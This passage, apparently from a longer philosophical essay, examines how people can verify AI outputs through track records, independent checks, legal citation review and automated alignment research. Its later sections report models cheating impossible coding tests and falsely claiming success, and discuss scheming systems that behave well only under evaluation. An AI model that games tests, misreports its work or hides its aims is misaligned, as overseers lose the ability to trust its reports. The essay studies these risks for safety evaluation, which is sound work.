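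Durán's later version groups the evidence into three types: technical performance, connection to established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant communities. He uses Wu and Zhang's network for recognising criminals' faces to argue that performance isn't enough. Its AUC was 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of scoring a random photograph of a criminal higher than a random photograph of someone else. Durán misreads this as classifying about 95% of the photographs correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

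Durán still considers the network unreliable because it has no connection to what is known about crime. This is an odd position for a reliabilist, because a network that could pick out criminals among strangers would be reliable even without a theory. A better objection is that the network's record covers only one collection of photographs, and there is little reason to expect the same success elsewhere. Scientific knowledge matters because it helps people judge which new cases resemble the tested ones.

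Checking the reasoning also helps people see what a track record measures. Durán describes a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate given the care those patients had received, but physicians had assumed that the predictions were based on everyone receiving the same care. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of the low rating, it would remove the care that had made the rating accurate.

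### Does transparency lead to a regress?

One argument for relying on track records is that demanding transparency leads to an endless regress. Suppose the doctor will trust the medical system only after a second program has shown which facts about the patient the system used. She then needs a reason to trust the second program. If that reason has to be an account of how the second program works, she needs a third program, and so on.

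Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, reports that some explanation programs give reassuring explanations even for untrained models. People therefore have to test these programs on models whose workings they already know, which amounts to giving the programs a track record.

But the regress stops if the doctor reaches something simple enough to check herself, as Cole's audience could check a multiplication. Reliabilism has a regress too. Durán and Formanek describe a simulation of segregation that starts from a random arrangement of people. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results can't be trusted, so researchers need a reliable test of that program too. Durán and Formanek accept that this requires a chain of reliable processes, and say they can't answer the question of where it ends. So the regress is no reason to prefer records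 to explanations, although it does show that explanations need testing.

### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a hospital picks 300 of its patients at random, and a panel of specialists finds that the system's recommendation was right for every one of them. If the system's true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. To find the 95% upper bound on the error rate p, statisticians solve

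(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.99%. With any higher error rate, a perfect record would have been less than 5% likely. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what one believed beforehand. It is about 95% for someone who initially thought every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, but would be lower for someone who knew that most systems of this kind are wrong 5% of the time.

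The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 recommendations came from 30 patients with ten visits each, and the system always got a patient's visits all right or all wrong, there would be only 30 independent cases, and the bound would be about 9.5%. How the published record was selected also matters. If a company tests 20 systems that each have a 1% error rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get all 300 cases right. Publishing only that system's record would make it look better than the others.

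### Which cases should count?

Even an honest record from a random sample applies only to the population sampled. Hatherley points out that whether a system is more reliable than a doctor can depend on whether they are compared on the whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the system is right for 90% and the doctor for 85%, but among the 100 who have had an ulcer the system is right for 70% and the doctor for 80%. The doctor then has good reason to prefer her own judgement for the 78-year-old with a past ulcer.

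An even closer match would be patients over 75 with an irregular heartbeat and a past ulcer, but there might be only ten of them. If the system was right for eight, its true success rate in that group could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing the group to match the patient more closely makes the estimate of the system's success rate less precise.

Hatherley concludes that computational reliabilism often can't settle whether to believe the doctor or the system. This doesn't make track records worthless, since the same difficulty arises with any use of statistics, including a surgeon's success rate. But somebody with medical knowledge has to judge which differences between patients matter.

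A difference can also matter when no one expects it to. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe a model trained on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could use a single galaxy to estimate how much matter a universe contains to within about 10%. But when trained on one family of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, even though physicists had built both to represent the real universe. More test cases from the first family would not have revealed the problem.

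### Questions that nobody can check

People most want to rely on a track record when they can't check an answer any other way. But whatever makes a question hard to check may also make it different from the questions in the record, which have known answers. A question often has a known answer because it was easy enough to solve or because there was plenty of data. Developers can also train a system more easily on questions with known answers, so the system may have had more practice at them.

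Suppose people can check the answers to 90% of the questions in a field, and an AI system is wrong on 0.5% of these and 30% of the rest. A developer who tests it on 300 checkable questions has a 22% chance of finding no errors. With 30,000 such questions, the developer could measure the 0.5% error rate quite accurately, but would still know nothing about the 30% error rate on the questions people can't check. AI safety researchers similarly worry that a model may behave well in tests but not elsewhere.

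OpenAI's 722 manuscripts raise the same problem. Even if every formal proof of their main results is correct, the results with such proofs aren't a random sample. Some of the others may lack a formal proof because the argument has a gap, rather than because nobody has written one yet.

A user could assume that the error rate on uncheckable questions is at most five times the rate on checkable ones. A bound of 1% on checkable questions would then give a bound of 5% on uncheckable ones. But the user would have to justify the factor of five with something other than the track record, such as an understanding of why the system makes mistakes.

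A better sample would be questions that nobody could check when the system answered them but that people can check now. To judge a forecast about the minimum wage, for example, people might check the system's forecasts from three years earlier. Even this sample leaves out questions whose answers can never be checked, and the system that made the old forecasts may no longer be in use.

### When the model changes

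Developers often update a model because its performance has declined as patients or hospital records have changed. Hatherley argues that updates create a further kind of opacity, in which even experts can't tell why the new version gives a different answer to the same input. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can also get different answers for identical patients.

An update can make a system more accurate on average and still make it harder to use. Suppose the old version was right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 970. All 30 of the new version's mistakes could be in cases that the old version got right, where doctors had learned to trust it. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates made people and AI systems perform worse together until the people adjusted.

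Human experts also change their minds, sometimes without telling their colleagues. Hatherley replies that experts can explain why they changed their minds, and that small changes to a model can have large and unexpected effects. The first reply is weaker for language models because they can also write an explanation, though the research on faithfulness shows that it may not describe what changed.

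Testing each new version can give it a record of its own, provided that developers don't keep choosing updates by their results on the same 300 cases. Hatherley objects that testing the system alone isn't enough, because what matters is how well the doctor does when using it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply computational reliabilism to the person and the AI system together. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people with AI help often did better than people alone, but on average didn't do better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A system's record therefore doesn't by itself show how well doctors do when using it.

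### Who answers for the record?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that reliability is all science needs. Modern research divides the work so finely that often nobody can vouch for the whole result. Many philosophers have concluded that scientists must therefore trust one another, which they distinguish from mere reliance. Scientists feel betrayed when a colleague fakes data, not just disappointed as they would be if a thermometer broke.

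According to the usual account of trust in science, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for an opaque AI system, and that the system can't take responsibility itself. She concludes that the usual account can't explain why relying on such systems is acceptable.

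The philosopher Uwe Peters replied in 2024 that much AI-based science can use models that aren't opaque, and that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it. His first answer doesn't help with opaque systems, but the second is convincing. Bayer sold aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. The company could still take responsibility for the purity of the tablets and for how it handled reports of side effects. A developer can likewise take responsibility for how it tested a model and what it told users about the failures.

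Koskinen is still right that we have to trust people, because people chose the cases in the record, judged the answers and decided what to publish. The example of the 20 systems shows how misleading a record can be if these people leave out the failures. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want AI systems to demonstrate their competence and recommend technical systems for tracing where information came from. Such tracing would make a record easier to check, but someone would still have to check it.

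### How a novice can judge an expert

Without a useful track record, a reader can look for other signs that an author knows the subject. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice may not understand their arguments, but can notice if one expert answers every objection and the other ignores them. Goldman called this indirect justification, because the novice judges the argument by how the debate goes.

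The novice can also ask whether other experts agree, what qualifications and reasons for bias each expert has, and how often each has been right. Sometimes a novice can check a prediction without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. For example, people who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Agreement is weak evidence if the other experts would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Agreement among a thousand copies of one model may therefore add hardly any evidence for the first copy's answer.

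Goldman suggested that quick, smooth replies might be a sign of expertise, but recognised that they might only reflect a polished style. They are an especially poor sign with language models, which reply fluently within seconds whether they are right or wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that human judges can also misread how a debate is going.

Philosophers disagree about whether such signs can give a novice knowledge or only a reason to trust an expert. A reliabilist can say that the novice knows the conclusion if the signs tend to pick out the expert who is right. Others can reply that the signs are evidence about the speaker, not the subject. If the expert later withdraws the claim, the novice has no support for it, while someone who followed the argument could reasonably think the expert was right the first time. On either view, the novice hasn't verified the argument.

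In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel pointed out that authorship is evidence about evidence. Learning that a careful mathematician wrote a proof gives a reader more reason to trust the steps they haven't read, even though it adds no step to the proof.

An argument is good or bad whoever wrote it, but the author's track record still matters because the reader may have missed an error. Suppose 90% of one author's proofs are sound and 50% of another's, and a reader catches 80% of unsound proofs without rejecting any sound ones. A proof that passes is then about 98% likely to be sound if it comes from the first author and 83% if it comes from the second. If the reader caught 99.9% of unsound proofs, the figures would be 99.99% and 99.9%. Authorship therefore matters less as the check gets better, and hardly matters at all to someone who runs a well-tested proof checker.

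"Written by an AI system" is also arguably too broad to be good evidence, since it covers systems with very different records. A reader who rejects an argument only because an AI system wrote it may be rejecting a good one. The model's name and version, together with its record on similar problems, would be more informative.

### Black holes and independent checks

The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, makes images of black holes from sparse and noisy data. Very different images can fit the same data, so the researchers use several methods and trust the features that appear in most of the results. These features include the ring around the black hole but not the bright spots on the ring.

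Machine learning is attractive because data arrive faster than researchers can analyse them. Doboszewski and Elder say that it can be reliable even though it is opaque. They ask researchers to use varied training data and keep track of possible biases. Researchers should first test a new method where other methods have already worked, and trust it beyond that only if independent methods agree. For example, the developers of α‑DPI, which uses a neural network to estimate features such as the ring's diameter, compared its estimates with those of established methods.

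Doboszewski and Elder also describe a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists then confirmed 1,701 of these, or about 68%. Doboszewski and Elder see this as a reliable use of an opaque method, and it was, but much of the reliability came from the scientists checking the images afterwards. Someone who accepted the network's findings without that check would have had much less reason to trust them.

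Independent evidence is harder to find for a method that goes beyond what the telescopes can resolve. PRIMO, another machine-learning method, produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp. It had learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots, whose assumed black hole mass was based partly on an earlier estimate from the same observations. If the new image fits that estimate, the agreement is not independent evidence for the mass. In a better test, PRIMO was trained on patterns of random noise and could still reconstruct images of black holes. This suggests that it doesn't simply reproduce its training examples, but it doesn't confirm every fine detail in the sharper image.

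### Confidence without verification

A track record supports every answer from the same group of cases equally. If a system is right 99% of the time, about ten of its next 1,000 answers will be wrong. The record can't show which ones, but reading the argument for each answer might.

A record of correct answers also doesn't show that the arguments behind them were sound. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes reach right answers through flawed derivations, and someone who graded only the answers would count these as successes. If the doctor finds a mistake in the system's argument, its good record may still be a reason to think the recommendation is right, but it doesn't make the argument sound. Even if specialists had graded the system's past arguments and found nearly all of them sound, she would have good reason to expect the same of this one, but nobody would have checked it,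 so she would be in much the same position as the followers of Burge's opaque genius.

For many decisions, a good track record is enough. A recommendation that is 99% likely to be right may be better than anything a doctor could work out in the time she has. But suppose a test the next day shows that her patient's kidneys are failing. If she had checked the system's argument and seen that it depended on normal kidney function, she would know that it no longer applies. With only the track record to rely on, she would have to ask the system again.

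## What can be verified when the steps are matters of judgement?

A company wants to know whether it can stop a former sales manager from working for a competitor, which her contract forbids for two years. It asks an AI system, which drafts a legal opinion. The system cites four cases in which courts enforced a clause like hers and concludes that the company would probably win. The cases are real, and the quotations from them are accurate. But in each case the clause applied to someone who had sold a business, and courts in many countries are more willing to enforce such clauses against sellers than against employees. The system doesn't mention this distinction or the strongest case for the other side, a recent appeal in which the judges refused to enforce almost the same clause against an employee.

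A program can check that the four cases exist, that the quotations match the published judgments and that the opinion gives the right courts and dates. A lawyer has to judge whether the difference between a seller and an employee matters. She might reason that a seller has taken money for the loyalty of the firm's customers and shouldn't win them back, whereas an employee may have no other way to earn a living. She then has to decide how far this applies to a well-paid manager who knows all the customers, and another good lawyer might decide differently. Because further information could overturn steps like these, she also has to look for anything relevant that the opinion left out.

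### Real citations that don't support the claim

AI-written legal work is notorious for citing invented cases, but these are the easiest fault to catch. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of court filings with real citations and confident language, in which no lawyer seems to have engaged with the record or the research.

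*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 5,140 citations by 15 models, of which 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a nonexistent provision. A program that only looked up whether each provision exists would therefore have caught about 3% of the bad citations. The AI judge that sorted the citations did much better. Three legal experts also checked some of the answers, and they agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a bad citation.

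A citation has to do more than support a sentence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if the cited page of an American case supports the sentence that cites it. It doesn't cover whether the decision binds the court, whether a later court overruled it, or how closely the facts match, which is the main question for the sales manager.

Rules can mislead in the same way. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites the US federal rule on appeals for a 30-day deadline. The rule is real and on the right topic, but the answer is too broad because the rule's next paragraph allows 60 days when the federal government is a party.

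Databases record how later courts have treated a case, but somebody has to interpret those later judgments first. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes a model that misread a judgment citing the 1984 case *Kail v. Heckler*. The later court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail* too broadly and left *Kail* itself unchanged, but the model concluded that the court had narrowed it.

### What the opinion leaves out

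An omission is harder to find than a bad citation because there is nothing on the page to look up. Graders in *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, can count the facts that the AI's memo leaves out because they have a list of the case's facts, written in advance. The company's lawyer has no complete list of relevant authorities, so she has to do her own search, preferably before reading the draft, which could influence where she looks.

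Reviewers of scientific papers face the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. The best AI reviewer, GPT‑5.5, caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would then ask whether they had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system flagged the omission.

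These results may be somewhat inaccurate, since Litvak didn't check all 100 errors by hand. He also didn't measure how many of the systems' other comments were justified. GPT‑5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch 71 errors. Deciding which of those comments matter also takes judgement.

### Judging the work or its source

A reader who can't fully judge a piece of work may know something about where it came from. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, one can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims or by considering its authors' reputation and the peer review it went through.

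Most evaluation mixes the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent one, so his alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, the polish of a legal opinion is weaker evidence of careful thought when a language model wrote it.

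Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research at the level of the best human experts. This is research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. People who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get things right, and not just to please them. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system, so they have to examine its output more closely.

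People can also study how the system behaves as tasks get harder. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3. This is better than an ordinary track record because it measures the effect of increasing difficulty. But the step from 2 to 3 may not resemble the step from 1 to 2, and a deceptive system could behave well only on the problems people can grade.

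### Why conceptual research is harder to evaluate

Some research aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In sciences like biology, people have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means, but new data can correct them, and they can check the mathematics reliably. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research has neither new data nor reliable methods to check it, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

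Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how people can check it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Legal advice falls in between. A court may eventually rule on the sales manager's contract, but the company needs the advice before it decides whether to sue.

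Carlsmith's main reason for pessimism is that people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. Philosophers still disagree about centuries-old questions, while biologists and physicists have reached agreement on a great deal. Labelling may explain part of this contrast, since questions tend to stop counting as philosophy once people learn to settle them by experiment. But alignment researchers often need answers before such experiments exist, for instance when they try to identify dangers from systems that nobody has built.

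He is nevertheless fairly optimistic. The AI systems he has in mind as researchers only have to match top human experts, so nobody has to evaluate superhuman work. A lot of alignment research is experimental, and experiments on AI models can run at computer speed. If AI systems could do the experimental work well, people could use them to test ways of evaluating the conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see what kind of help lets readers find them. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion, so the results could be measured.

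Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because they want AI systems to do other work that is hard to grade, such as designing products. Relying too much on this incentive would be a mistake, since a company can usually recover from a bad product design. Carlsmith also accepts that any argument for a system's safety will be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into an estimate of the risk.

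### A wrong assessment without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on that estimate in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them.

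Bowkis and colleagues assume that none of the agents doing the research is sabotaging it, but argue that the assessment could still be confident and wrong, because people systematically misjudge some research tasks that have no clear criteria for success. People can judge other tasks well without clear criteria. For example, hardly anyone can define what a bus looks like, but people recognise one reliably. By contrast, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, and it took new experiments and Einstein's theory to change their minds.

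Deciding what an experiment shows about a new AI system is more like the second case. Researchers measure proxies, such as the system's answers in honesty tests, the behaviour of weaker models or signals inside the network, because they can't safely put the system where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Somebody then has to judge how well a good score on the proxy predicts the system's behaviour after deployment. This judgement can be wrong even if the code and the statistics are correct.

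Agents that learn from people's judgements will also learn people's mistakes, and training for approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. In one example, an agent names a test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is trivial to fix, but somebody has to notice it first. Later agents might use arguments that reviewers can't follow well enough to find the errors, because the arguments rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read.

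Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports as evidence that current models already pass off bad work as good. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT‑5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misreport their work. But the developers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often reviewers would miss misreporting on research tasks.

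Other sciences can recover from many errors of judgement because later experiments expose them. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the error. This worry seems justified for the final decision to deploy, but less so for the smaller judgements along the way, since researchers can first test many of them on weaker systems.

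### Five studies or one?

Even if every study is sound, someone has to combine them. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new system is safe. Five studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the developer can multiply the odds:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1.

This gives a probability of 243/244, or 99.6%, that the system is safe. But if all five studies repeat the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 3 to 1, and the probability is 75%. The probability that it is unsafe is then about 60 times higher, at 25% instead of 0.4%.

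Checking each study separately can't show which figure is right. A referee could repeat every calculation and correctly agree that each study favours safety by 3 to 1, whichever figure is right. The developer needs to know how the studies are related.

Even a small chance that the tests overlap can change the answer a lot. Suppose a safe system passes each study's test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the five tests are really one test. If the tests are separate, a safe system passes all five about 59% of the time and an unsafe one about 0.24% of the time. If they are one test, the pass rates are still 90% and 30%. Weighting the two cases gives about 62% for a safe system and 3.2% for an unsafe one. If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, the odds that it is safe are now about 19 to 1, or 95%. Over 90% of the remaining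 risk comes from the possibility that the five tests were one.

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers all suggest that a new system isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, they can all fail together. A shared technique is easy to see, but other connections between papers are harder to notice, and comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal them. When two fair coins are tossed, for example, the first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent of each other, yet together they determine the third.

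### Counting the independent votes

Experiments on panels of AI judges show how large the overlap can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and measured how often the models made the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

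k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable dissent from the majority. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten AI judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompts didn't get rid of the shared errors.

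Litvak's results look more encouraging, since combining all his systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. The difference is that one reviewer is enough to flag an error, while a vote goes wrong whenever most judges share a mistake. Several models may therefore be more useful for collecting objections than for voting on a conclusion, provided somebody has time to sort the good objections from the bad.

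Kohli could measure the overlap because he had people's answers to compare with. Developers deciding whether to deploy a new system don't have a list of correct answers about what it will do, so they have to estimate the overlap between their studies from what they know about the methods, which is another judgement.

### Can experiments provide the feedback?

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues' argument is to replace human judgement with measurement wherever possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite the argument and try to avoid the problem by using benchmarks to test whether a fix works. They chose ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these failures out of small models. Each agent proposed a method, trained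 a model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from experienced researchers on all seven failures where the two were compared, though the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

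This is a good answer for failures that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues claim it only for those. The benchmarks are still proxies, and people had to choose and validate them. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so a better score on a proxy can leave the underlying problem in place. Using several different benchmarks helped, for much the same reason that independent studies help. But some of the benchmarks rely on a language model to grade answers. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also the same model as the agents, so it could have shared their blind spots.

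The main target models had only about two to seven billion weights. These scores don't show whether the same methods would work on a system that can recognise a test and hide its aims. Experiments can reduce the number of judgements in a safety assessment, but someone still has to decide what the results imply about the new system.

### Can easier judgements replace a hard one?

Another reply is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, which works quite well for the legal opinion. A lawyer who would struggle to assess the whole document can decide whether a particular page supports a particular sentence, and then whether the difference between sellers and employees matters. The second question still requires judgement, but it is narrower, and she can look up how other courts have answered it.

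The missing appeal decision is different, because no question about the four cited cases would reveal it. An opponent could find it, and the sales manager's lawyer has every reason to look. Once she cites the decision, the company's lawyer can read it and see that it concerns an employee with nearly the same clause. Debate can thus turn an omission into a claim that someone can check, if the opponent can find what is missing. A critic who isn't an opponent can also help. According to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, criticism written by an early OpenAI model helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided, on a task that wasn't hard for people.

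Bowkis and colleagues accept that smaller questions are useful if people can answer them more reliably than the original one. But they point out that some of the smaller questions in a safety assessment will still be hard. For example, assessors might have to judge how far the results of an experiment on a weaker model, deliberately trained to misbehave, apply to the new system. Experts could disagree about this, but most methods for dividing up a task assume that a person can answer each part clearly and correctly.

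Their other objection is that somebody has to combine the answers. This is less serious when a conclusion follows from all its premises together, because Adams's theorem then limits the uncertainty however the premises are related. The theorem doesn't help when several pieces of uncertain evidence favour the same conclusion. In the example of the five studies, the answer could be 75% or 99.6% depending on how much the studies overlap. Safety assessments contain a lot of evidence of this kind, so dividing up the work leaves one of the hardest judgements, how to combine the evidence, until the end.

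### Is human research any better?

Human researchers also rely on proxies, misjudge evidence and share assumptions. If they have to assess new AI systems anyway, what matters is whether using AI for the research would make the assessment worse. Bowkis and colleagues think it would make errors harder to find, because models are trained for approval, make unfamiliar mistakes, resemble their own copies and produce so much research. These are good reasons for concern, but they don't show how often reviewers miss errors in comparable human and AI research.

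Some features of research done by AI systems could make it easier to check. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to describe its method before it saw any results and couldn't change the description afterwards. A separate check compared the description with the code. Few human researchers would accept this for every experiment. People can also rerun an AI researcher many times on a problem whose answer they know, which they can't do with a human colleague, who would remember the first attempt.

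AI reviewers already come close to human ones by some measures. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), an automated reviewer agreed with the consensus of human reviewers about as well as those reviewers agreed with one another. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), AI reviews raised all of the human reviewers' major concerns for 17 of 20 computer architecture papers. But both experiments use human reviewers as the standard, so they can't show whether an AI reviewer would catch errors that people systematically miss, the kind that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

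Developers may also be harder to convince than the argument suggests. They know that AI-written research contains mistakes they can't locate, so they may give each result less weight. Suppose they count the five studies as only two independent ones. The odds are then 9 to 1, and the probability that the system is safe is 90%. That is still too high if the studies all repeat one piece of evidence, and far too low if they are independent. Discounting makes a confident mistake less likely, but it also means ignoring some good research, and choosing the right discount again requires knowing how much the studies overlap.

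A fairer comparison would be to give human and AI researchers the same problems, wait until the answers are known, and count the errors that reviewers missed in each group's work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something similar, using completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. Such a test could show whether AI research is harder to review than human research on problems that people eventually solved. People would still have to judge how similar unsolved problems are to the ones in the test.
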